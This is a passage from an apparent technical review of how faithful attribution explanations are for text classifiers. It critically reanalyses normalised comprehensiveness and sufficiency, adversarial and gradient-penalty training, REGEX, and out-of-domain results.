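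Some differences between models remain after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method, DecompX, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on film reviews and 0.44 for the corresponding RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that the simplifying assumptions of attribution methods hold less well for RoBERTa, but they have not tested this.

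### Evidence from 32 adversarially trained classifiers

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) raised a similar objection in *Robust Infidelity*, using a different method. They replaced tokens with an "unknown" token in order of their integrated-gradients scores until the prediction changed. Their fidelity score is 100 minus the average percentage of tokens replaced, so a higher score means that fewer replacements were needed to change the prediction. A text whose prediction never changes gets the worst possible score.

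One of their examples shows why that can be unfair. A classifier gave the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", the three highest-scoring words, lowered the probability to 71.7%. Masking the next two words raised it to 94.8%. The explanation had ranked the most influential words first, yet the phrase got the worst score because the prediction stayed positive throughout.

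Crothers and colleagues then trained BERT and RoBERTa on a mixture of ordinary texts and adversarial attacks. They used four kinds of attack on four datasets, which gave 32 models. The table shows fidelity on unaltered texts. For the adversarially trained models, it gives the range across the four attacks.

| Dataset | BERT, ordinary | BERT, adversarial | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, adversarial |
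|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 49.1 | 45.4 to 49.9 | 45.5 | 42.0 to 49.2 |
| Tweets about climate change | 67.8 | 65.8 to 69.4 | 72.2 | 68.8 to 72.4 |
| Wikipedia comments | 30.4 | 41.2 to 64.3 | 11.8 | 28.0 to 61.3 |
| Other online comments | 10.3 | 32.1 to 80.5 | 5.0 | 60.3 to 86.9 |

On the first two datasets, adversarial training changed the score by less than four points, lowering it slightly more often than raising it. On the two sets of comments, where the task is to detect toxicity, it raised the score in all 16 cases, once by more than 80 points. Crothers and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect on the score, although Yoo and Qi's results had suggested otherwise.

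The large rises are hard to credit to better explanations. About 91% of the Wikipedia comments are harmless, and masking words rarely turns a harmless comment into a toxic one. The ordinary RoBERTa model kept its prediction on 86% of these texts no matter how many tokens were masked, compared with 9% for BERT, even though the two models were almost equally accurate. Adversarial training may simply have changed what the models predict for a text full of unknown tokens. Random scores would have helped check this, but the comparison doesn't include them.

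Crothers and colleagues propose calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking", because a low score can be a sign of robustness. A model that still recognises a comment as harmless after several of its words are masked gets a lower score.

### Why REGEX's normalised scores don't solve the problem

Li and colleagues also call their scores normalised, but they use Carton and colleagues' correction, which divides by the drop in output when the whole text is removed. (Their paper describes the reference input as one with no token erased, but that would make the divisor zero, so they must mean the empty text.) The outputs of all four small models fall from 1 to 0 when the text is emptied, so the divisor is 1 and the linear models keep their comprehensiveness scores of 0.75 and 0.90. The correction adjusts for how far the output can fall, but not for how few deletions it takes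 to make it fall.

The rationale lengths in REGEX's tests make this matter more. Suppose a linear classifier reads a 100-word review and relies equally on either 5 or 20 of the words, and the explanation is perfect in both cases. With Li and colleagues' five rationale lengths, the scores are:

| Words the model relies on | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
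| 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

Because the model is linear, these figures are both its normalised comprehensiveness and its normalised sufficiency. Averaging over all 100 removal steps, as Edin and colleagues do, would bring the comprehensiveness scores much closer together, at 0.98 and 0.91. They suggest that this dilution of the difference explains why normalisation had less effect on long texts. REGEX's tests put most of their weight on short rationales, so a model that learned to rely on fewer words could score much higher on both measures even if its explanations were no better.

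### REGEX compared with random attribution

Li and colleagues also report scores for random attribution, which help show how much of each gain comes from the model. The table gives random attribution's normalised sufficiency, then the lead that three methods had over it. Each cell shows the plain model first and REGEX second. Each lead is the method's published average minus random attribution's.

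| Dataset | Random attribution | Lead of integrated gradients | Lead of DeepLIFT | Lead of scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38 → 0.30 | 0.03 → 0.19 | 0.04 → 0.41 | 0.13 → 0.38 |
| IMDB | 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.04 → 0.19 | 0.04 → 0.46 | 0.23 → 0.48 |
| Yelp | 0.23 → 0.35 | 0.02 → 0.18 | 0.06 → 0.47 | 0.09 → 0.47 |
| Digital music | 0.34 → 0.50 | 0.05 → 0.12 | −0.03 → 0.16 | 0.22 → 0.23 |
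| Pantry | 0.25 → 0.55 | 0.02 → −0.03 | −0.06 → 0.27 | 0.21 → 0.24 |
| Instruments | 0.16 → 0.52 | 0.01 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.30 | 0.18 → 0.30 |

On the instrument reviews, integrated gradients' sufficiency rose from 0.17 to 0.58, but random attribution's rose from 0.16 to 0.52. Nearly all of the apparent improvement therefore came from the model keeping its prediction when given almost any selection of words. On the pantry reviews, integrated gradients did slightly worse than random attribution after REGEX, although its raw score had nearly doubled.

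On SST, by contrast, random attribution's sufficiency fell from 0.38 to 0.30 while all five real methods improved, so a general tolerance of missing words cannot explain the gains there. It cannot explain most of the gains on IMDB and Yelp either.

Subtracting random attribution's score also removes some of REGEX's apparent failures. On the instrument reviews, integrated gradients' comprehensiveness fell from 0.29 to 0.19, but random attribution's fell by the same amount, from 0.26 to 0.16. Across five methods and six datasets, the lead over random attribution rose in 27 of 30 cases for sufficiency and 24 of 30 for comprehensiveness. It rose in every case for DeepLIFT and scaled attention. For the other three methods, it changed little on the Amazon data.

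The two robustness terms still account for most of DeepLIFT's improvement on SST when it is measured by this lead. Without alignment, they raised its lead in sufficiency from 0.04 to 0.32, and the full method raised it to 0.41.

Subtracting the random score removes a change that affects all selections of words equally, but not the advantage of relying on fewer words, so these leads are not a substitute for NAOPC. In the example of the 100-word review, random attribution would average about 0.17 whether the model relied on 5 words or 20. A perfect explanation would therefore lead it by 0.67 when the model relied on 5 words and by 0.39 when it relied on 20.

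The published averages do set some bounds on how close DeepLIFT came to the best possible score. The upper limit must be at least as high as the best method's score and cannot exceed 1, and the lower limit lies between zero and random attribution's score. For comprehensiveness on the pantry reviews, the plain model's best method scored 0.42 and DeepLIFT scored 0.15, so DeepLIFT's position between the limits was at most

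$$\frac{0.15}{0.42} \approx 0.36.$$

With REGEX, DeepLIFT scored 0.52 and random attribution 0.15, so its position was at least

$$\frac{0.52 - 0.15}{1 - 0.15} \approx 0.44.$$

DeepLIFT therefore moved closer to the best possible score on these reviews, whatever the exact limits were. By the same reasoning, its sufficiency rose on the pantry reviews and on IMDB. In the other cases, including SST, the bounds overlap or are too close to separate after rounding.

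This calculation uses averages over a whole dataset, while NAOPC normalises each text separately. It also has the same weaknesses as the original scores, including their reliance on the unfamiliar texts that deletion creates. Still, it is some evidence that REGEX changed more than just the limits, at least for DeepLIFT.

### Relying on fewer words can be a real gain

A model that bases its decision on three words is easier to check than one that uses thirty, because a short explanation can cover nearly everything the model used, and a reader can judge whether those few words justify the label. If REGEX only made models rely on fewer words, it could still be worth using, but its explanations would be shorter but no more faithful.

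Edin and colleagues recommend measuring this property separately, with the entropy of the attribution scores. If $p_i$ is word $i$'s share of the total score, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The entropy of the attribution scores is 1.85 bits for the first linear model and 1.16 bits for the second. Raising 2 to these powers gives about 3.6 and 2.2, a rough count of the words each model effectively uses. For a real classifier, however, the entropy describes the model only if the attribution scores are faithful.

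Crothers and colleagues warn that robustness or fairness may matter more than using as few tokens as possible. A classifier that depends on one word is easy to mislead by changing that word. Spreading its reliance over several synonyms makes it safer but tends to lower its comprehensiveness score.

The gradient penalty tends to spread a model's reliance over more words, while adversarial training can concentrate it on fewer. Comparing unnormalised scores could therefore favour adversarial training even if the explanations were equally faithful under both methods.

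### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published NAOPC results for classifiers trained with a gradient penalty, adversarial training or REGEX. Edin and colleagues did not retrain or retest REGEX, so their objection makes its gains uncertain but does not disprove them.

The test would take little compute on short texts. SST has 1,821 test sentences of about 20 tokens. With a beam size of 5, the search takes roughly 2,000 forward passes per sentence, or 3.6 million for the whole test set. At the speed Edin and colleagues report, this would take a little over an hour per model. A retrained model might need a wider beam, and a fair comparison would need several training seeds and random attribution for each version. Long film reviews would take far longer, but a random sample would probably be enough to show whether an increase as large as DeepLIFT's remains.

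## Do robustly trained models point to the right evidence?

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are hard to compare between a model and its retrained version. An alternative is to calculate attribution scores on complete inputs and compare them with evidence identified in advance. In real texts, this evidence is usually words that people marked, so the comparison measures plausibility. In artificial data, the experimenter decides where the evidence is, so the comparison tests faithfulness more directly.

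### Marked evidence in hospital records

After a hospital stay, a medical coder reads the patient's records and assigns codes for diagnoses and procedures, which hospitals need for billing and statistics. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to suggest these codes from discharge summaries. (Edin also led the work on NAOPC.) The coder must still check each suggestion, so it helps to see which of the thousands of words in a summary support it.

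For 302 of the summaries, professional coders had marked words that justify each code. Edin and colleagues used 181 of these for training, along with about 48,000 unmarked summaries, and kept 60 for validation and 61 for testing. Each test summary has about 14 codes. The classifier is a version of RoBERTa pretrained on medical text, with a final attention layer that has separate weights for each code.

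They trained this classifier in five ways, with ten random seeds each. The plain version uses only the classification loss. The supervised version also trains the attention weights to match the marked words. The third adds the gradient penalty, and the fourth uses adversarial training with projected gradient descent on the embeddings.

The fifth, token masking, starts with two copies of a trained plain model: a teacher $f_t$ that stays fixed and a student $f_s$ that continues training. For each batch it has two steps:

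1. Find a mask $M$ that hides as much of the text $x$ as possible without changing the student's output much. $M$ is close to 1 where the text stays visible and close to 0 where the mask token's embedding replaces it, so the method minimises

$$\lVert M \rVert_1 + \beta\, \lVert f_s(x) - f_s(x_M) \rVert_1.$$

2. Round the mask, which then hides about 90% of the input, and adjust the student's weights to minimise

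$$\lVert f_s(x) - f_t(x) \rVert_1 + \lambda\, \lVert f_s(x) - f_s(x_M) \rVert_1.$$

The first term in step 2 keeps the student's predictions on full texts close to the teacher's. The second trains the student to ignore whatever the mask hides, so a better sufficiency score would be weak evidence of better explanations, as with saliency-guided training. Agreement with marked words avoids this problem because the explanations come from full texts.

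To measure agreement, Edin and colleagues highlighted every token with a score above a threshold and calculated F1, which combines precision, the share of highlighted tokens that the coders had marked, with recall, the share of marked tokens that they highlighted. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of F1 over ten seeds. AttInGrad is a new attribution method from the same study.

| Attribution method | Plain | Supervised attention | Gradient penalty | Token masking | Projected gradient descent |
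|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 42.2 ± 3.7 | 37.7 ± 5.9 | 37.0 ± 5.5 | 35.4 ± 8.3 |
| Input × gradient | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 32.0 ± 1.4 | 33.0 ± 0.7 | 33.1 ± 1.4 | 31.4 ± 1.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 32.2 ± 1.7 | 33.1 ± 1.3 | 33.4 ± 2.8 | 31.4 ± 4.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 31.2 ± 1.5 | 31.3 ± 1.2 | 32.2 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.4 | 30.9 ± 1.5 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 43.0 ± 1.9 | 41.2 ± 4.0 | 41.9 ± 3.4 | 39.3 ± 7.1 |

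Random scores get an F1 of only 0.4, so all five methods find much of the marked evidence.

### Small gains from robust training

The gradient penalty raised the F1 of input times gradient by 1.4 points, which is about as much as one plain model typically differs from the average plain model. With ten seeds on each side, however, the standard error of the difference is only

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.2^2 + 0.7^2}{10}} \approx 0.44,$$

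so the gain is about three times its standard error and probably not an accident of the seeds. Token masking's gain of 1.5 points is about 2.6 times its standard error. The gains for integrated gradients are of similar size, but they are barely larger than their standard errors because the seeds vary more. For attention and AttInGrad, the effects of both kinds of training are well within the noise. Projected gradient descent lowered F1 slightly for all five attribution methods, each time by less than one standard error.

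These standard errors leave out the uncertainty from testing on only 61 documents. Edin and colleagues therefore retrained the models without the marked training documents and tested them on 242 marked summaries, including the original 61. Input times gradient scored 32.0 with the plain model, 33.2 with the gradient penalty, 33.1 with token masking and 31.3 with projected gradient descent. DeepLIFT also improved, by 1.2 points with the gradient penalty and 1.0 with token masking. The gains from the gradient penalty and token masking are therefore repeatable for these two attribution methods, but small.

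The robust models predicted the codes about as accurately as the plain models, with an F1 of 68.0 or 68.1 compared with 67.7. One possible reason for both results is that the training was very mild. The gradient penalty had a weight of 0.00001, and projected gradient descent could move each number in an embedding by at most 0.00001. These settings were selected by a search over a wide range of values, so stronger training may have worked less well, but the study doesn't report how explanations change with the strength of the training. The robust training took about 36 hours per model, compared with 8 hours for a plain model. Token masking added only 2.5 hours to the plain training.

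The F1 scores in the table also cover codes that the model should have predicted but missed. For codes it predicted correctly, token masking raised the F1 of input times gradient from 33.4 to 35.4, while for missed codes the score hardly changed (27.2 to 27.4). The correct predictions deserve more weight, since a model that missed a code may not have used the marked evidence at all.

### AttInGrad and the punctuation problem

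AttInGrad multiplies a token's attention weight by its input-times-gradient score, using the L2 norm:

$$a_i = \alpha_i \left\lVert e_i \odot \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists number by number. Suppose "hypertension", a full stop and "patient" have attention weights of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, and input-times-gradient scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Attention ranks the full stop first, but the products are 0.15, 0.06 and 0.04, so AttInGrad ranks "hypertension" first.

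Switching from attention to AttInGrad raised the plain model's F1 from 36.6 to 41.5, and switching from input times gradient to AttInGrad raised it by 9.9 points. No robust training method produced a gain nearly as large as either. AttInGrad also needs no retraining and only one backward pass per code. With token masking, AttInGrad reached 41.9, roughly matching attention with supervised training (42.2) even though the token-masking model was trained without marked evidence. Edin and colleagues emphasise this result, but token masking contributes very little to it, since AttInGrad already reaches 41.5 on the plain model.

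AttInGrad helps partly because attention often falls on tokens with no letters or digits, such as punctuation and line breaks. These made up 32.2% of the tokens in the test summaries but only 5.8% of those in the marked evidence. Plain models with more of these tokens in their top five tended to have lower F1 and comprehensiveness. Edin and colleagues suspect that the encoder stores information about nearby words at these positions. The training loss doesn't constrain where the encoder puts this information, so the location can vary with the seed. This would explain why attention's results vary so much.

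To test how much this matters, they set the scores of all such tokens to zero. Attention's F1 rose from 36.5 to 40.2 and AttInGrad's from 41.5 to 42.4, which cut AttInGrad's lead from 5.0 points to 2.2. They conclude that AttInGrad must do more than filter out punctuation, but the remaining lead is smaller than either method's standard deviation between seeds.

AttInGrad also did better than attention on faithfulness tests of the same plain models. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.82 to 0.86, and sufficiency improved from 0.29 to 0.22 (lower is better). Input times gradient had worse comprehensiveness (0.75) but better sufficiency (0.17). These scores can be compared because the models are the same. Still, the product doesn't estimate any clearly defined effect of a word. If the encoder moves all the information about "hypertension" to the next full stop, the word may get almost no attention,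 and AttInGrad will give it a low score even if its gradient is large.

### What caused the gains?

The F1 scores measure plausibility, so we can't tell from them whether robust training made the models rely more on the marked words or made the gradients reflect the same reliance more accurately.

Edin and colleagues had expected robust models to ignore more irrelevant words, but say they have too little evidence to conclude that this caused the gains. They tested whether the attribution scores were less spread out, as measured by entropy, and found almost no difference. For input times gradient, entropy was 0.74 for the plain model, 0.74 with the gradient penalty and 0.73 with token masking. They call this test inconclusive because other changes in the scores could have raised the entropy at the same time. They also warn that many of their experiments had low statistical power and that they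 tested only one kind of model on data from one hospital.

The results for supervised attention are easier to interpret. Training on the marked words raised attention's F1 by 5.6 points, but raised that of input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT by only 0.1 to 0.4. If the models had started to rely much more on the marked words, the scores of these three methods should have risen more. The researchers therefore think the training mainly corrected attention's faults as an explanation. Ferreira and colleagues found much the same on film reviews.

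The study also reports comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the retrained models, and uses them to claim that token masking with AttInGrad is more faithful than supervised training with attention. Yet it calls AOPC unsuitable for comparing different models and criticises Yoo and Qi, and Li and colleagues, for using it that way. Robust training also changed the scores only slightly. For input times gradient, comprehensiveness rose from 0.75 to 0.76 or 0.77, and sufficiency was between 0.14 and 0.17.

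### A closer look at the highlighted words

In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) examined the same models' highlights more closely. They chose the supervised model and the unsupervised model with the best explanations, and used AttInGrad for both. The unsupervised model had been trained with the gradient penalty.

For each code, Beckh and colleagues classified the highlights by how well they matched the marked evidence, from an exact match to no overlap. The supervised model highlighted at least one correct token in about 80% of cases. The two models' highlights fell into the same category in 74% of cases, but the supervised model had more exact matches and fewer complete misses. Beckh and colleagues recommend supervised training when exact matches matter, and consider the gradient penalty similarly successful otherwise.

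This comparison can't show that the gradient penalty helped, because it doesn't include a plain model. It also uses the best of ten seeds, and AttInGrad's average F1 was slightly lower with the penalty than without it. The gradient-penalised model still needs some annotations, because the threshold for highlighting a word came from annotated validation documents.

In the individual examples, the coders marked only as much evidence as they needed to justify a code, whereas the models often highlighted every mention. Suppose a summary mentions "hypertension" four times and the coder marked only one. If a model relies equally on all four mentions, a perfectly faithful explanation has 100% recall but 25% precision, which gives an F1 of 40%. Many of the scores in the table are close to 40%, so some of the highlights counted as errors may be correct.

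The models also highlighted drugs, such as "ACE" (a class of blood-pressure drugs) as evidence for hypertension and "acyclovir" for shingles. A coder may not accept a drug as proof of a diagnosis, but a classifier could easily learn to use it. If it did, the highlight is faithful, and training that removed the highlight could raise F1 by making the model rely less on the drug, by hiding that reliance, or both. Two of the researchers, who have basic medical knowledge, judged that about half of the highlights that didn't overlap with the marked words had the same meaning as those words.

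### Images where half the picture is irrelevant

There is stronger evidence for robust training from images. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients carry more information about the label than pixels with small ones. Their test, DiffROAR, extends the remove-and-retrain method. It keeps only the top-ranked $k$ per cent of pixels in every image, trains a new network on the result and measures its accuracy. It then does the same with the bottom-ranked $k$ per cent and takes the difference:

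$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k).$$

Random scores average zero, and a negative value means the ranking is worse than random. On four image datasets, adversarially trained networks had consistently positive values. Ordinary networks often did not, although simple fully connected networks did on photographs of house numbers.

Like other tests that retrain, DiffROAR doesn't show what the original network relied on. Shah and colleagues therefore created BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other contains a pattern that is the same for every class. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

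They call the cause feature leakage. In other images, the digit is where the pattern is in this one, so the network has learned to respond to changes there. They prove that this happens in ordinary networks with one very wide hidden layer, trained on a simplified version of the data.

These gradients are faithful in one sense, since the network may respond to a small change in the irrelevant block. They mislead only someone who wants to know which part of this image led to the prediction. Similarly, the word "film" in "Slow, superb film" had the largest gradient but contributed little.

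Text classifiers might suffer from feature leakage too, since evidence can also appear almost anywhere in a text. In the planted-shortcut tests of Bastings and colleagues, the L2 norm of the plain gradient did well on BERT without robust training, but it often did badly on two-token shortcuts in an LSTM. Ordinary BERT models therefore have less room for improvement than the image networks did, at least when the evidence is one or two special tokens. It would be worth repeating the shortcut test with adversarially trained models, especially LSTMs.

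### Protein sequences and random noise

Biologists write proteins as sequences of letters that stand for amino acids, so protein data is closer to text than images are. In *Identifying regularization schemes that make feature attributions faithful*, Adebayo, Stanton and colleagues built three artificial tasks from sequences of 40 such letters. In one task, a sequence belongs to the positive class if it contains at least six letters in a row from the set V, I, Y, F, W and L. Every sequence also contains a distractor, a stretch that mixes some of these letters with others and gives no information about the class.

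The researchers used only models that classified the test sequences perfectly and kept their accuracy when the distractor was removed. They measured precision, the share of the top-scoring positions that belong to the real signal. The table shows the range of precision across the three tasks for a small convolutional network. Weight decay penalises large weights.

| Training | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
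|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.41–0.45 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Dropout | 0.32–0.39 | 0.81–0.89 |
| Weight decay | 0.45–0.52 | 0.86–0.88 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.79–0.82 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs during training nearly doubled the precision of the plain gradient, to 0.8. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that noise can replace adversarial training without its loss of accuracy. The results support a weaker claim, because adversarial training reached a precision of 0.99. The artificial tasks also can't show that noise gives better accuracy, because the adversarially trained models classified the test sequences perfectly too. As evidence that adversarial training lowers accuracy, the researchers cite results on photographs, where a robust classifier got 71% right and an ordinary one 80.4%.

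Some of the published results may contain copying errors. The results for low and medium noise are identical except in one place, and those for two strengths of adversarial training are identical.

There is a simple reason why noise might have a similar effect to adversarial training. Take a classifier with two classes whose score $z$ is linear in the input, and add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number. The average loss is then approximately

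$$L + \tfrac12 \sigma^2\, p(1-p)\, \lVert \nabla z \rVert_2^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. The extra term has the same form as the penalty in virtual adversarial training, with $\sigma$ in place of the attacker's limit $\epsilon$. Noise needs no search for the worst direction, so each training step costs about the same as usual, but most of the noise points in directions that hardly affect the output. In a 20-token text with 768 numbers per token, the noise must be about 124 times as long as the adversarial shift to produce the same penalty. At that size the approximation may no longer hold, and the noise could damage the meaning of the text.

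The protein results suggest that adding noise to the embeddings is worth trying for text classifiers, since it takes much less computation than adversarial training. But the protein networks had only four layers, and the signal was a single unbroken stretch of letters. A fine-tuned BERT classifier starts from pretrained weights and often has to combine evidence from different parts of a text.

In the protein study, switching from the plain gradient to integrated gradients raised precision from about 0.43 to 0.84 without retraining, slightly more than noise did. As in the medical study, a developer with an ordinary model could gain at least as much from a better attribution method as from most of the robust training, without replacing the model.

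## Do explanations stay faithful on text from another domain?

A developer may train a classifier on film reviews and then use it on restaurant reviews. The classifier will probably make more mistakes on the restaurant reviews, so people most need an explanation they can trust there. A new domain is also a good test of input-gradient regularisation and adversarial training. Input-gradient regularisation penalises gradients only at the training texts, so it might improve explanations only for similar texts, which would help users little.

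A restaurant review is ordinary English, even if the classifier was trained only on film reviews. The usual faithfulness tests make it unnatural by deleting words, so the classifier's input is then both unnatural and from another domain. Fine-tuning on masked film reviews prepares a classifier for film reviews with gaps, but this may not satisfy the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues for restaurant reviews with gaps.

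Accuracy on a new domain is separate from faithfulness. *ER-Test* (2022) reports that training on human highlights made little difference to predictions on the original kind of text but greatly improved them on text from other sources. Ferreira and colleagues found that such gains do not show that the model relies on the highlighted words.

### Why scores can rise on unfamiliar text

Chrysostomou and Aletras ran the main study of faithfulness out of domain, using the six datasets later used to test REGEX. SST, IMDB and Yelp form one group, and the three kinds of Amazon review form the other. They fine-tuned BERT on each dataset and tested it, without further training, on the other two in its group. F1 fell in all 12 pairs, by 0.1 to 10.7 points, and the researchers expected faithfulness to fall as well.

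Across five attribution methods, normalised comprehensiveness was higher on a new domain than on the model's own domain in 41 of 60 comparisons, and normalised sufficiency was higher in 21. Higher scores are better for both measures.

Much of the rise in comprehensiveness has little to do with the explanations, because random attribution's score rises too. For the model trained on Yelp, DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB, while random attribution's was 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19. DeepLIFT's lead was therefore 0.04 on all three datasets. If we subtract random attribution's score throughout, comprehensiveness rises in only 21 of the 60 comparisons.

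Lower confidence could explain why comprehensiveness rose more often than sufficiency. Suppose a classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.95 on a familiar text and 0.50 on an empty one. A drop of 0.10 is then 0.10/0.45 = 0.22 of the null difference. If the probability is only 0.75 on an unfamiliar text, the same drop is 0.10/0.25 = 0.40. Comprehensiveness therefore rises from 0.22 to 0.40 if removing the rationale causes the drop, and sufficiency falls from 0.78 to 0.60 if keeping only the rationale causes it. Chrysostomou and Aletras did not test this explanation, but random attribution's two scores did move in opposite directions in eight of the 12 pairs.

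They recommend trusting an attribution method on a new domain only if it beats random attribution there. Scaled attention always did, but some other methods did not. For the model trained on instrument reviews and applied to pantry reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.22 with attention and 0.25 with DeepLIFT, compared with 0.27 with random attribution.

For a pantry review that began "Delicious and at a good price", the explanation of the model trained on pantry reviews gave most weight to "delicious", while the explanations of the two models trained on music-related reviews favoured general words such as "good". The explanations of the music-trained models may still be faithful, since a model that has rarely seen "delicious" probably has to rely on other words.

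### Classifiers that read only the rationale

Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested two kinds of classifier that predict from selected words alone. FRESH trains a new classifier on another model's top-scoring words, while HardKuma jointly trains a word selector and a classifier.

In nine of the 12 out-of-domain pairs, HardKuma's F1 did not differ significantly from that of an LSTM reading the full text. This is weak evidence that the two do equally well, because there were only five runs of each and some results varied widely. When trained on SST and tested on IMDB, HardKuma averaged 65.7 with a standard deviation of 15.1, compared with 71.9 for the LSTM. When trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, both models scored below the 50 that guessing would give.

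FRESH matched full-text BERT in five of the 12 pairs when it used scaled attention or DeepLIFT to select words. It did worst when trained on Yelp and tested on SST, where its F1 was 59.3 with scaled attention, compared with 86.8 for full-text BERT. This may be partly because Chrysostomou and Aletras set the rationale length by the test dataset, so a classifier trained on about 15 words per Yelp review was tested on three or four words per SST sentence.

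Chrysostomou and Aletras also checked whether models trained on different domains rank a text's words in the same order. The rankings from integrated gradients and input times gradient agreed strongly and those from DeepLIFT hardly at all, yet classifiers trained on the words DeepLIFT selected performed better. They conclude that weak agreement indicates less reliance on accidental patterns in the training data. A simpler possibility is that some gradient scores mostly reflect the pretrained BERT weights that both models start from, as Zafar and colleagues' comparison with untrained models suggested.

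### Explanations as language changes

Text can also differ from a classifier's training data because it was written later. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, fine-tuned BERT on older texts from six datasets of news, fact-checks and reviews, then tested it on texts from the same period and from two later ones. For each of eight attribution methods, they divided the normalised scores by those of random attribution, so a value above 1 is better than chance.

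On news topics and both sets of Amazon reviews, the model became less accurate over time, but sufficiency, a measure of faithfulness, showed no clear trend for most methods. Scaled attention was the steadiest method and stayed above 2.16 times the random score on Yelp in every period. LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP generally scored no better than random.

The highlighted words changed with the age of the texts. For a misinformation classifier, scaled attention often highlighted "web", "site" and "published" in the older texts, but "video", "social" and "post" in the newest ones.

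Zhao and colleagues also argue that sufficiency is unreliable, even on texts from the training period. On news topics, DeepLIFT scored below random on sufficiency and input times gradient scored above it, yet a FRESH classifier found DeepLIFT's words more useful than those chosen by input times gradient. On the later Yelp reviews, a classifier given DeepLIFT's words reproduced about 80% of the original model's predictions, against 55% for input times gradient. These results show that sufficiency is a poor guide to how informative the words are. But FRESH tests a new model and sufficiency tests the original one, so the two could disagree even if both were accurate.

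*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) is a related study that used records of financial transactions instead of text. Ozechi replaced the five features that an explanation ranked highest with typical values and measured how much a fraud detector's score changed. Between the earliest and latest of four periods, this change shrank by 3.5% to 10.7%, depending on the detector. When Ozechi used an old detector's explanations to choose which features to replace for a retrained detector, the score changed by 72% to 77% as much as it did with the new detector's own explanations, though still about 14 times as much as with random features. Explanations therefore need recomputing after retraining, even when the old ones still look reasonable.

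### Does REGEX's improvement transfer?

Li and colleagues repeated the out-of-domain tests with REGEX. Their figures for the plain model match those of the earlier study, as they did on in-domain text. The table shows normalised scores for the film and restaurant reviews, with the plain model first and REGEX second.

| Trained on → tested on | Sufficiency: random | Scaled attention | DeepLIFT | Comprehensiveness: random | Scaled attention | DeepLIFT |
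|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST → IMDB | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.32 → 0.46 | 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.54 → 0.75 | 0.27 → 0.61 |
| SST → Yelp | 0.32 → 0.24 | 0.56 → 0.51 | 0.35 → 0.45 | 0.21 → 0.22 | 0.48 → 0.70 | 0.24 → 0.59 |
| IMDB → SST | 0.24 → 0.30 | 0.35 → 0.72 | 0.28 → 0.68 | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.33 → 0.51 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 0.35 → 0.32 | 0.48 → 0.81 | 0.36 → 0.79 | 0.21 → 0.20 | 0.45 → 0.71 | 0.26 → 0.64 |
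| Yelp → SST | 0.41 → 0.33 | 0.45 → 0.76 | 0.44 → 0.75 | 0.17 → 0.16 | 0.24 → 0.57 | 0.21 → 0.55 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 0.18 → 0.38 | 0.34 → 0.83 | 0.25 → 0.82 | 0.19 → 0.13 | 0.34 → 0.74 | 0.23 → 0.70 |

When the model trained on SST was tested on Yelp, scaled attention's sufficiency fell from 0.56 to 0.51. Random attribution's sufficiency fell further, so scaled attention's lead over it rose from 0.24 to 0.27. The lead over random attribution rose on both measures for all five attribution methods in all six of these pairs.

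How much of the gain transfers to new domains depends on the training data and the measure. For models trained on IMDB or Yelp, DeepLIFT's lead in sufficiency grew nearly as much on new domains as on the original one. For the model trained on SST, it grew by 0.37 on SST but by about 0.2 on the other two datasets. For that same model, DeepLIFT's lead in comprehensiveness grew more on the new domains than on SST. With REGEX trained on SST, comprehensiveness was higher out of domain for all five methods, although Li and colleagues write that their scores are higher in domain except for Yelp.

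The results on Amazon reviews are weaker. When the model trained on instrument reviews was applied to digital music reviews, integrated gradients' sufficiency rose from 0.22 to 0.59, but random attribution's also rose, from 0.21 to 0.56. Attention got worse on some pairs of domains. When a model trained on pantry reviews was applied to instrument reviews, attention's comprehensiveness fell from 0.40 to 0.13, just below the random score of 0.14.

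Whether faithfulness appears to rise or fall in a new domain can depend on how one adjusts for random attribution. In the transfer from instruments to digital music, scaled attention's sufficiency rose from 0.38 to 0.82. The difference between its sufficiency and that of random attribution also rose, from 0.17 to 0.26, but the ratio of the two, which Zhao and colleagues use, would fall from 1.8 to 1.5.

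REGEX did not make predictions more accurate on new domains. Its F1 on the full texts was lower than the plain model's in nine of the 12 pairs, by up to 3.6 points.

### REGEX's rationales on new domains

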